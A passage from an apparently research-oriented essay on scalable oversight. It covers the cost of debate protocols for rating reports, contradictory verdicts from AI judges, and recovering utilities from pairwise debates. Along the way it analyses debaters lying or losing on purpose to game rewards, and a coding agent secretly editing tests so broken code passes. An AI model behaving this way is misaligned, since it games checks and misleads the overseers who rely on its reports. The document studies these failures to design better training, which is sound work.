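- For a yes, ρ = *k*/(*k* − *T* + 1).
- For a no, ρ = (*n* − *k*)/(*T* − *k*).

For a long report, ρ is close to value / margin for a yes and (1 − value) / margin for a no. It is therefore much easier to show that an excellent report falls short of a standard than to show that it meets one. If 90 of 96 claims hold, it would take three misjudged claims to overturn either a yes at a standard of 88 claims or a no at a standard of 93. But ρ is 30 for the yes and only 2 for the no, because Bob has 90 claims to search in the first debate and six in the second.

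### The price of a search

The number of runs a verdict takes is roughly proportional to ρ, so we can use ρ to compare how many runs different verdicts need. The table shows a binary search on the example report, which has 64 true claims, until only one possible count is left.

| Threshold | Right answer | Counts still possible | ρ | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Yes | 48–96 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
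| 72 | No | 48–71 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 60 | Yes | 60–71 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| 66 | No | 60–65 | 16.0 | 36.6 |
| 63 | Yes | 63–65 | 32.0 | 68.6 |
| 64 | Yes | 64–65 | 64.0 | 132.6 |
| 65 | No | 64 | 32.0 | 164.6 |

The first four debates place the report on one of the 16 levels at a total price of 36.6. The debates at 60 and 66 account for 28.8 of that, or about four fifths. Finding the exact count takes only three more debates but raises the total price to 164.6.

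Each verdict brings the next threshold closer to the value, and halving the margin doubles ρ, so later debates take more work. In a series that keeps doubling, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, the last term is larger than all the earlier ones put together. The total work therefore grows like 1/precision, although the number of debates grows only like log(1/precision). In the table, the total so far multiplied by the number of counts still possible stays between about 165 and 265 as the number of possible counts falls from 49 to one.

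This weakens the case for searching at all. If every debate took the same effort, a full ladder of 15 thresholds would take nearly four times as much as a search with four debates. When effort is measured by ρ, the ladder takes 59.5, only 63% more than the search, because most of its thresholds are far from the value and easy to settle. A ladder with all 96 thresholds takes 433, or 2.6 times as much as the seven-debate search. In general, the ratio of the ladder's effort to the search's grows only logarithmically with the precision, and the trainer can run all the ladder's debates at the same time.

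For a report this short, neither method saves any human effort. To catch a false answer 95% of the time in each debate, the four-step search needs 10, 11, 37 and 47 runs, or 105 in all. Each run ends in one human judgement, so a person could check all 96 claims with less work. The savings come with longer reports. If 6,400 of 9,600 claims held, a search for the same 16 levels would need 116 judgements. In Lovett and Zhang's example of an average, the measure is likewise at most 1/ε for a precision of ε, however many items go into the average.

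The total rises further if the claims need arguments of their own. If Alice has to defend each of the 96 claims with a majority of papers, and ρ is 4 for each of those arguments, every figure in the table quadruples. With a second such level, the figures would be sixteen times those in the table. As long as the claims are about equally hard to defend, the factor is the same at every threshold, so each extra bit of precision still doubles the total.

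### Could fewer checks be enough?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask. If every split has a ρ of at least the stated size and the final claims are all different, a judge needs at least 0.9ρ^*d* human judgements to be right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. This holds even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest Bob's help.

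The debate at 66 shows why. The right answer is no, but it would be yes if two of the 32 false claims were true. If those two could be anywhere among the 32, then *m* judgements have at most an *m*/16 chance of finding one of them. By the proof, at least 15 judgements are needed. The protocol uses 47, so a better method might use fewer, but the number needed would still depend on the margin.

The extra work in Li and colleagues' protocol comes from assuming that Bob knows something is wrong but can't see what. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) instead studies debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always point to the step that Alice got wrong. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge then needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is log₂(*s*) to find the step and 3 for its result and two inputs. For a million steps, that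 is about 23 bits, however narrow the margin.

Most real critics would probably fall in between. If two of the 66 claims Alice marks as true are false, and Bob can narrow his suspicions to ten claims that include both, his chance of picking a false one rises from 1 in 33 to 1 in 5. A report's claims also tend to share sources and calculations, so finding one error may expose several others. Li and colleagues suggest looking for protocols that use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They doubt that anyone could open the black box itself, which would mean reading the "code" behind a person's judgement.

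*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) achieves the same rate in auditing, without any debate. A company states what share of its model's outputs pass some test. An auditor must accept the figure if it is nearly right and reject it if it is off by more than a set amount, and may do either in the gap *g* between the two. An auditor who samples outputs alone has to evaluate a number proportional to 1/*g*². If the company evaluates that many and reports the results, the auditor can spot-check a number proportional to 1/*g*, and the paper proves that fewer would not be enough. An extra bit of precision then doubles the auditor's evaluations instead of quadrupling them. The method also covers average ratings, using a random threshold for each item to turn its rating into a yes-or-no answer.

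A single untrusted AI system can also replace the two debaters in some cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a computation as ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. In the paper's simplest settings, the number of human answers the judge needs is then proportional to 1/ε. Li and colleagues' measure is more flexible, because Bob can concentrate on the claims that matter. If Alice wrongly argues for a no at 66 by marking two true claims as false, a claim drawn from all 96 exposes her 1 time in 48, but a claim drawn from the 32 she marked false exposes her 1 time in 16.

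### Verdicts that nobody can defend

A trainer who needs the value to within 0.05 doesn't need a verdict at a ρ of 64, but can't avoid thresholds with such a high ρ in advance. If a report has exactly 48 true claims, the first debate of the search has a ρ of 48, which is more than the total for the example report's four-step search. Limiting ρ reduces the resources the search uses, but it leaves some questions unanswered.

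With ρ limited to 10, catching a false answer 95% of the time takes at most 29 runs. For the example report, an honest Alice can defend a yes at thresholds up to 58 and a no at thresholds from 68 upwards. ρ is 9.1 at 58 and 8 at 68. She can't defend either answer at the nine thresholds from 59 to 67.

The trainer should record those nine thresholds as *unresolved*. When Alice loses because her argument was too sensitive, nobody has shown her answer was wrong, and recording her failed yes as a no would rate the report too low. The trainer can instead ask for a defence of yes and a separate defence of no, and record a verdict only if one of them survives every run. The trainer then runs two searches, one for the highest threshold where yes survives and one for the lowest threshold where no survives.

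A yes at 58 and a no at 68 mean that between 58 and 67 claims hold, so the value lies in the interval from 0.60 to 0.70. A trainer who needs a single number can use the midpoint, 0.65, and be off by less than 0.05. The interval has about the same width for any report, because the unresolved zone covers roughly *k*/ρ claims below the true count and (*n* − *k*)/ρ above it, for a total of *n*/ρ. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 narrows the example report's interval to between 61 and 65 claims.

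The edges of the zone show how many claims hold only if Alice marks every claim honestly. In that case, if she can defend a yes at 58 but not at 59, the formula for ρ implies that exactly 64 claims hold. But the protocol's guarantee of catching her only covers cases where her overall answer is wrong. If 63 claims held, she could mark one false claim as true, which would bring ρ at 58 under the limit. Her yes would still be correct, and there is a 63% chance that all 29 runs would miss the false mark.

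The unresolved zone also gives Alice a reason to lie in training. At a threshold of 62, yes is the right answer, but an honest Alice is certain to lose. If she falsely marks four more claims as true, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob catches her in only 1 run out of 17. A trainer who rewards wins in single runs would therefore teach her to exaggerate. Two changes together would help: giving her half the reward of a win for declaring a question unresolved, and rewarding a win only if she survives all 29 runs. With four false marks, she would survive them all 17% of the time. She would still be tempted to lie at a threshold of 59, where one false mark is enough and she would survive all 29 runs 64% of the time.

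Human error also limits precision. Li and colleagues assume that the human always judges the final claim correctly. If the human misjudges even 1% of claims at random, an honest Alice wins all 47 runs at a threshold of 66 only 62% of the time. The trainer would therefore have to tolerate some losses, and could then tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one only if the human's error rate were well below 1/ρ.

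Couteau and colleagues' audit protocol works only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement between the company's evaluations and the auditor's. If the two would disagree about three of the 96 claims, the gap has to be wider than six claims. With a gap of 12, the auditor has to do about four times as much work as if the two always agreed.

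## What if the judge says yes at a high threshold and no at a lower one?

Suppose the judge decides in one debate that at least 72 of the example report's 96 claims hold, and in another that fewer than 60 do. The two verdicts can't both be right, because any report with at least 72 true claims also has at least 60. A yes at a higher threshold and a no at a lower one for the same item is called a *monotonicity violation*. Here both verdicts are wrong, since 64 claims hold, but the trainer can infer from the contradiction only that at least one of them is.

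The same rule applies to a judge who gives credences. "At least 72 hold" implies "at least 60 hold", so the credence in the first claim shouldn't be higher than in the second. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, anyone who accepts the implication but still gives the first claim a higher credence is contradicting themselves.

One mistake can cause several violations. If the judge gets every verdict on the 15-step ladder right except for a no at 24, that no contradicts all six yeses from 30 to 60. The trainer can better estimate the number of mistakes by finding the fewest verdicts that would have to be reversed to remove every violation, which here is one.

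### How much noise alone explains

Random error is the simplest cause. Suppose a ladder has five thresholds, the right answers are yes, yes, yes, no, no, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. By my calculation, which is not a published result, all five verdicts are right in 59% of ladders, and 26% of ladders contain a violation. The other 15% have no violation but at least one wrong verdict. For example, one mistake at the third threshold gives yes, yes, no, no, no, and a perfect judge could give those same verdicts to a slightly worse report.

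An orderly ladder is right only about 80% of the time, and adding thresholds doesn't help. An orderly ladder is one level off in a given direction when only the verdict next to the true switch is wrong, which is a ninth as likely as no mistakes at all. It is two levels off when only the two nearest verdicts are wrong, which is an 81st as likely, and so on. Adding these up in both directions gives one wrong orderly ladder for every four right ones. With 15 thresholds, 74% of ladders contain a violation, but 20% of the orderly ones are still wrong. In general, if each verdict has a probability *p* of being wrong, about 1 − 2*p* of orderly ladders are right, so at *p* = 0.25 only half are.

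Violations reveal fewer of the judge's mistakes when those mistakes fall mainly near the true value. If the average error rate stays at 10% but all the mistakes fall on the two thresholds closest to the value, each of those two verdicts is wrong 25% of the time. Only 6% of five-step ladders then contain a violation, while 38% contain a mistake but no violation.

It is also optimistic to assume that a judge's errors at different thresholds are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake at neighbouring thresholds, violations become rarer but the rating is no more accurate. A judge who always credits the report with six claims too many never produces a violation, and neither does one who says yes to everything.

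### Anchors, vague scales and different arguments

The threshold in the question may itself affect the judge. Psychologists call a number an *anchor* if it pulls people's estimates towards it. Suppose a threshold of 72 pulls the judge's impression of the example report halfway from 64 claims to 72. The impression is now 68, which is below 72, so the verdict is still no. The pull alone never reverses a verdict, but it cuts the apparent margin from eight claims to four, so random error reverses the verdict more often. An anchor could cause a violation without random error if the judge took a high threshold as a hint that the report must be good.

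Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that irrelevant numbers can make an AI model contradict itself more. They asked for the probabilities that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session, and calculated the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, this profit rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. It rose much more when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. These were forecasts, not ratings, but every question on a ladder also contains a different number.

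A vague scale causes a different problem, because the judge may not mean the same thing by "0.7" in every debate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar case in which the marking rules for Thai bar exam essays didn't cover one boundary, and one examiner read it differently from two others. Of 26 AI judges, 22 gave marks in or near the range of those two examiners, three gave marks in between, and one came close to the first examiner. If the rules allow two readings, a judge could use one at one threshold and the other at the next.

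Finally, the debaters may argue differently each time. Bob might expose two serious errors in the debate at 60 but spend the debate at 72 on a trivial one. A judge who sees only one transcript at a time could then give sensible verdicts that contradict each other.

A trainer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If the verdict changes when the judge rereads the same transcript, the cause is noise. If it changes only when the debaters argue the question again, the cause is the arguments. To test for anchoring, the trainer can ask whether at most 24 claims are false instead of whether at least 72 are true, which is the same question with a different number. Defining the value as a count of claims removes most of the vagueness.

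### Tests on AI forecasters

Most of the evidence on violations comes from forecasting, where researchers can check whether answers fit together before anyone knows which are right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked two early models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to forecast figures that can only move one way over time, such as a world record or the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest, for five different years. The forecasts were badly out of order on 42% of the questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16% for GPT-4.

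They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Unlike a ladder, this test keeps the standard fixed and changes the item.

Randomness was not the main cause of these contradictions. In another test, which used reworded questions, Fluri and colleagues found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the serious inconsistencies. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would do little to remove the contradictions.

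Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested the rule on pairs of events in which the first implies the second. OpenAI's o1-mini broke it by more than a small tolerance on 27% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and 18% of pairs based on news articles. Across the models they tested, breaking the rule was only loosely correlated with less accurate forecasts, so an orderly ladder is a weak sign of accuracy in practice as well as in theory. The correlation was 0.51 on the first set of questions and 0.21 on the second, compared with 0.92 and 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities.

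Newer models still contradict themselves, though by less. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) built about 1,560 series of questions with rising thresholds, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% or at least 5%. They asked GPT-5.1 each question separately and let it search the web. Forecasts for neighbouring thresholds were out of order by an average of 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Averaging ten runs cut this by 53%, so noise explains much of the inconsistency but apparently not all of it.

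No published experiment up to December 2026 appears to have given AI judges a full series of quality thresholds and counted the contradictions in their answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses 20 evenly spaced thresholds, but they are cut-offs for the judge's confidence, and the paper tests whether agreement rises with confidence.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models a ladder, although it measured the models' own choices. The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and answered each of the 11 questions 50 times. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the amounts together or one at a time, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't move. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer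 models are stable because they calculate the expected payoff, which is the same however the question is put. A judge may be similarly stable if it can count true claims, but it has no such calculation to rely on if it has to rate "overall quality".

### What people do with price lists

Economists have used ladders on people for decades. The best-known version, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), offers ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the riskier one steadily improving down the list. Someone with settled preferences should switch from safe to risky at most once, but some people switch back and forth, which economists call *multiple switching*. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) notes that such lists are demanding, so these people may be confused. They may also hardly care which of two similar lotteries they get. Some experimenters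 prevent multiple switching by asking people only where they would switch. This guarantees a single switching point, but people may be no surer of their answer than before.

The choice of thresholds can also affect the answers. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's *Measuring risk aversion with lists* found that removing some rows from Holt and Laury's list systematically changed people's choices. A trainer who looked for violations within a single list would miss this, because the answers to the full list and to the shortened one can each contain no violations.

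Surveys that put a price on public goods have a related problem. In the *double-bounded* version, an interviewer might ask whether a household would pay $20 a year to protect a lake, then ask about a higher price after a yes or a lower one after a no. The final estimate can depend on the opening price, which economists call a *starting-point effect*. People may take the first price as a hint about what the lake is worth, or resent being asked for more after they have agreed to pay. The two questions are a short binary search. The second price is always on the side that the first answer left open, so no pair of answers can contain a violation.

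### Repairing a ladder

The trainer needs a rule for turning a contradictory ladder into a rating. One option is to go up the ladder and stop at the first no. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) uses a similar rule to read price lists, taking the earliest row that meets its definition of a switch. The trainer could also use the highest yes, count the yeses, or choose the single switch point that conflicts with the fewest verdicts. The example report belongs on the level from 60 to 65, and the table applies all four rules to it when a single verdict is wrong.

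| Rule | Wrong no at 24 | Wrong yes at 90 | Wrong yes at 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first no | 18–23 | 60–65 | 66–71 |
| Take the highest yes | 60–65 | 90–96 | 66–71 |
| Count the yeses | 54–59 | 66–71 | 66–71 |
| Best-fitting switch point | 60–65 | 60–65 | 66–71 |

Under the first two rules, one bad verdict can outweigh all the others. Li and Lin proved that counting limits the error to one level per mistake, and the best-fitting switch point is unaffected by an isolated mistake far from the value. Every rule fails in the last column because the ladder contains no violation to repair.

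Which of the two better rules to use depends on where the judge makes mistakes. On the five-step ladder, if every verdict has the same 10% chance of being wrong, the best-fitting switch point gives the right level 73% of the time (breaking ties at random) and counting does so 63% of the time. If the mistakes all fall on the two thresholds closest to the value, the switch point is right only 56% of the time, while counting is still right about 63% of the time. In that case, two mistakes on opposite sides of the value cancel out in the count, but they move the best-fitting switch point to the wrong level.

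If the trainer holds several debates at each threshold, they can use the share of yeses instead of a single verdict. Suppose that ten debates at each of the thresholds 54, 60, 66 and 72 give shares of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The shares should never rise as the threshold goes up, but here they rise from 0.5 to 0.7. *Isotonic regression* replaces them with the closest sequence that never rises, measured by the sum of squared changes to the shares. It averages any neighbours that are out of order and repeats until none are left. Here 0.5 and 0.7 both become 0.6, giving 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2.

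The total is 2.3 both before and after the repair, so a rating based on counting yeses doesn't change. If the lower thresholds always get a yes and the higher ones always get a no, the whole ladder averages 10.3 yeses, which corresponds to about 65 claims. The repair does change the point where the judge goes from mostly yes to mostly no. The original shares hit one half at 60, rose again, and fell below one half only after 66. The repaired shares cross one half only once, between 66 and 72. A straight line between those two points puts the crossing at 67.5 claims, which is further from the true count of 64 than the rating from counting yeses.

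Pooling can also make a correct forecast wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Pooling turns both into 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and is now 5 points too high. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. It can never rise, because pooling moves the forecasts to the nearest sequence in the right order, and the true chances are also in that order.

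The gain may be small, however. Yuan and colleagues forced GPT-5.1's forecasts to satisfy all the rules linking related questions, including the ladders, while changing the forecasts as little as possible. This removed every contradiction but reduced the squared error by only 2.8%. A small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them reduced the error by 9.3%, although a few contradictions remained. Without the reasoning, it reduced the error by 2.7%. When it read ten lines of reasoning about the same question instead of related ones, it reduced the error by 8.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from rereading the evidence rather than from making the numbers agree. For a trainer, this suggests responding to a violation by going back to the transcripts or holding another debate before smoothing the numbers.

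### Preventing contradictions

A trainer could instead run one debate about how many claims hold and ask the judge to rule on every threshold at once, from the same transcript. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit from betting against the model almost to zero. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking the judge for one graded verdict, to which the experimenter applies the thresholds. This makes contradictions impossible, but the judge has to state something close to the rating itself.

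Making the verdicts consistent this way may not make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 its own forecasts and told it to make them consistent, it removed every contradiction, but the squared error rose by 4.0%. Also, because all the thresholds share a transcript, if Bob misses an error, he misses it at every threshold. The verdicts are then consistent, but the rating they give is too high.

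Another approach is to keep the debates separate but hold the debaters to their earlier answers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice marks every claim in the report as true or false. The trainer could require her to use the same marks at every threshold and could carry over the judge's ruling on any claim. Alice could then no longer defend a claim at the threshold of 72 if she had given it up at 60. But wrong rulings would carry over too. If the judge wrongly rejected five true claims, the example report would be credited with only 59, and the judge's answers would be consistent across thresholds but put the report one level too low.

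Binary search produces no violations, but only because it skips the redundant questions that could reveal one. If the judge wrongly says no at 48 and the search ends at 42 to 47 claims, one more debate at 54 would probably produce a yes and expose the mistake. Such checks add relatively little to the total ρ if they are some distance from the value. When the search correctly ends at 60 to 65, checks at 54 and 78 add about 8 to the total of 36.6, or roughly a fifth.

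### Debaters who know the rule

If the debaters know how the trainer will turn the verdicts into a rating, they can choose which thresholds to contest hardest. Suppose Alice wants a high rating and Bob a low one. If the trainer stops at the first no, Bob needs to win just one of the ten debates he should lose, and a random error rate of 10% alone gives him a 65% chance of doing so. If the trainer takes the highest yes, Alice has a 41% chance, at the same error rate, of winning at least one of the five debates she should lose.

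Counting gives every verdict equal weight, so each debater would put the most effort into the thresholds where the judge is easiest to mislead, however far they are from the value. With the best-fitting switch point, a lone false yes at 90 gains Alice nothing, and both sides would concentrate on the debates at 60 and 66, which are the hardest to judge.

Searches can also reward a debater for losing on purpose. Suppose Alice always argues for yes and earns a point for each debate she wins. In a correct search on the example report, she wins at thresholds 48 and 60 and loses at 72 and 66, for two points. If she deliberately loses at 48, the next three thresholds are 24, 36 and 42, and she wins all of them easily, for three points. The report is then rated three levels too low. Bob would also rather lose the first debate, because winning it would leave him with one point instead of two.

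*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies the same problem in economic experiments. In its example, an experimenter raises a sure payment until the subject prefers it to a lottery, then pays out one of the subject's choices at random. A subject who understands the procedure will refuse some payments they prefer to the lottery, because larger payments appear only if they refuse the smaller ones. Echenique and Prasad show that a payment based only on the subject's final decision makes honest answers optimal again, even with a binary search.

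The trainer could similarly reward the debaters for the final rating instead of for each win, so that Alice earns more when the rating is higher and Bob earns more when it is lower. Alice would then have no reason to lose at 48. But Bob would have a strong reason to win there by any means available, because a wrong no at 48 lowers the example report's rating by three levels, while a wrong no at 60 lowers it by only one.

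## Can pairwise debates recover how much better one behaviour is?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent could fix the bug (A), report that it couldn't (B), or secretly edit the tests so that the broken program passes (C). Li and colleagues mention test editing as a cheat that AI systems often find when their training environment has a flaw. In pairwise debates, a judge who never errs would judge A better than B and B better than C.

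These verdicts rank the behaviours but don't determine how much better one is than another. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the verdicts, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that preferences of this kind fix a utility function only up to an increasing transformation, so the trainer can stretch or squeeze the scale in any way that keeps the order.

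### What a ranking costs

Gu and Xu worked out how many comparisons it takes to sort *n* items when each verdict is wrong with probability *p*:

(1/*I*(*p*) + 1/((1 − 2*p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*))) *n* log₂(*n*)

*I*(*p*) is the information in one verdict, as in the formula for noisy binary search. The first term covers the information needed to specify the order, and the second covers checking each behaviour against its neighbour. Without errors the bracket equals 1, so sorting 16 behaviours takes 64 comparisons. At *p* = 0.1 the bracket is about 2.28 and the total is 146, and at *p* = 0.25 the total is 420. These totals include only the leading terms, so they are accurate only for long lists. With 16 behaviours and a perfect judge, an ordinary merge sort never needs more than 49 comparisons.

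Sixteen behaviours form only 120 pairs, so a trainer who holds 146 debates must repeat some pairs. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, the trainer in effect gets only one comparison per pair. Gu and Xu cite a proof that no method can then reliably recover the exact order of a long list. The trainer can still place most behaviours close to their correct positions.

Sorting also requires a separate debate for each of the 15 neighbouring pairs, because no other comparison reveals the order of two neighbours. These are the closest pairs, and near ties are the hardest debates to judge. The formula assumes the same error rate for every pair, so it is probably optimistic.

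### Why training needs more than an order

Suppose the coding agent can either report failure every time or try a risky method that fixes the bug half the time and edits the tests the other half. If fixing the bug has utility 1 and editing the tests has utility 0, the risky method averages 0.5. Reporting failure could have utility 0.9 or 0.1, and the pairwise verdicts would be the same. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it would train the agent to report failure in the first case and to use the risky method in the second.

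Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training method that learns only which of two responses is better can always choose the best model. Their proof uses two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two developers who care mostly about different prompts would still give the same verdict on every pair of responses. The method must therefore choose the same model for both developers, and it is the wrong model for one of them. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units, but the other wins two comparisons out of three by making two small improvements worth 0.2 each.

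They also tested whether knowing how much better one response is helps in practice. Labellers compared responses from two models that differed on only three prompts, and stated how much they would pay for each improvement. A training method that used these amounts chose the model the labeller preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a method that used only which response won each comparison.

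### Reading the gap from win rates

The usual way to get sizes from pairwise verdicts relies on the judge being inconsistent. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives each item a score *r* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the Bradley-Terry model is the standard basis for reward models, which score outputs when developers train an AI system on human preferences. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the win rates unchanged. The difference between two items' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so a 75% win rate corresponds to a difference of 1.10 and a 95% win rate to 2.94.

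Suppose a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time without a debate and 95% of the time after one. The gap between their scores, in log-odds, grows from 1.10 to 2.94, although neither behaviour has changed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate. If those changes carried over to pairwise debates, debate would widen the gaps on GPT-5.2's scale and narrow them on Claude Sonnet 4's. A trainer therefore shouldn't mix scores from different judges or debate formats.

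*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) explains the problem using a *sensitivity* parameter. A chooser with zero sensitivity picks at random, and one with unlimited sensitivity always picks the better option. Choices depend only on the sensitivity multiplied by the difference in utility, so doubling the sensitivity and halving every difference would produce the same win rates. More debates would not help separate sensitivity from the size of the utility differences.

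The trainer can cancel out the judge's sensitivity by setting the worst behaviour's utility to 0 and the best's to 1. Suppose C is the worst and A the best. If B beats C 75% of the time and A beats B 95% of the time, the gaps are 1.10 and 2.94, so B's utility is 1.10/4.04, or 0.27. A judge who is twice as sensitive would give win rates of 90% and 99.7%, which also put B at 0.27. The exact shape of the curve matters less here. Mazeika and colleagues use a normal distribution instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic one, which would put B at 0.29 if the noise were the same for every behaviour.

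This correction requires the judge to be equally sensitive on every pair, and Whitfill and Slocum give a good reason to doubt that. Almost everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and almost everyone prefers accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are near 100%, so under the model both improvements are equally important. A win rate measures how easily the judge can tell which option is better, and that can be as easy for a trivial improvement as for a vital one.

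A utility model can predict choices well and still be wrong about how much better one option is than another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities to the pairwise choices of seven AI models, and these utilities correctly predict 94% of held-out choices. But predicting which option wins only requires knowing which has the higher utility, so the result mainly confirms the order of the options.

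The method also gets worse as the judge gets more accurate. A perfect judge gives win rates of 0% or 100%, which the formula turns into infinite gaps, so the trainer can't tell how large the real gaps are. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) points out that win rates close to 100% already cause trouble. Suppose X beats Y 99% of the time and Y beats Z 2% of the time. The model then implies that X beats Z 67% of the time, but if the first figure were 98%, it would imply exactly 50%. A hundred debates can't reliably tell 98% from 99%, because the standard error is about one percentage point. Debate is supposed to make the judge more accurate, so if it works, it removes some of the noise this method needs.

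### Comparing with items of known value

The trainer could instead compare each output with reference items. Suppose someone prepares 15 reference reports with 6, 12, 18 and so on up to 90 true claims out of 96. A debate about whether a new report is better than the reference with 60 true claims is in effect a threshold debate at 60, so a binary search over the references places the new report on one of 16 levels. At *p* = 0.1, this takes about 11 debates per report, or 170 for 16 reports. That is only slightly more than the estimate for ranking the 16 reports, and it gives the trainer values as well as an order.

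People may also find it easier to compare two items than to judge one against an abstract standard. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) describes experiments in which 100 people did each task. Comparisons derived from scores usually contained more errors than direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer.

Finding the values of the references is the hard part. With reports, the trainer can plant a known number of false claims. A behaviour such as admitting failure has nothing similar to count, so somebody has to choose a scale. Whitfill and Slocum choose money and assume that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with the price lists it gives to AI models.

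Quantities of something else can also serve as references. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In principle, an exchange rate like this depends only on which quantities the model values equally, so estimating it doesn't require noise in the judge's choices. But the rate only gives the value of one life in terms of another, so the trainer still has to decide whether ten lives are worth ten times as much as one.

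Health economists face the same problem in *time trade-off*, where the references are healthy lives of different lengths. If a person thinks that 20 years with an illness are as good as 13.3 years in full health, the illness gets a weight of 13.3/20, or 0.665. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) report an experiment in which this was the average weight for the mildest of three conditions. The calculation assumes that every healthy year is worth the same. The weight fell to 0.611 when they allowed for people valuing some years more than others, and to 0.492 when they also allowed for *loss aversion*, the tendency to count losses more heavily than equal gains.

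### Comparing with a gamble

Gambles can be used to measure how much better one behaviour is than another, even if the judge never errs. Healy's choices between a cheeseburger and a chance of winning $20 work this way. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory behind them in the 1940s. In a pairwise debate, the question is whether B is better than a gamble that gives A with probability *q* and C otherwise. The value of *q* at which the verdict changes is B's utility on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

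Suppose that reporting failure has a utility of 0.7, which the trainer doesn't know. A binary search with a perfect judge would go like this:

- Is it better than a 50% chance of a real fix and a 50% chance of edited tests? Yes.
- Is it better than a 75% chance of a fix? No.
- A 62.5% chance? Yes.
- A 68.75% chance? Yes.

B's utility is therefore between 0.6875 and 0.75, so the step from editing the tests to admitting failure is worth between 2.2 and 3 times as much as the step from admitting failure to fixing the bug.

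If the judge makes random errors, the trainer can repeat debates or use noisy binary search. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) instead fits a utility function to many choices and assumes each choice depends on the options' average utilities plus random noise.

The theory rests on four axioms, which Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sparks of Rationality*:

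- *Completeness*: the judge can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if X is at least as good as Y, this stays true when the same chance of a third option replaces part of each.

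Continuity ensures that the search has an answer. It fails if C is so bad that the judge would reject even the smallest chance of it. Independence lets the trainer use that answer in other decisions. For example, if B has a utility of 0.7 and a fourth behaviour has 0.4, an agent that does each with 50% probability is as good as a 55% chance of A. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem, notes that independence is often the most controversial axiom.

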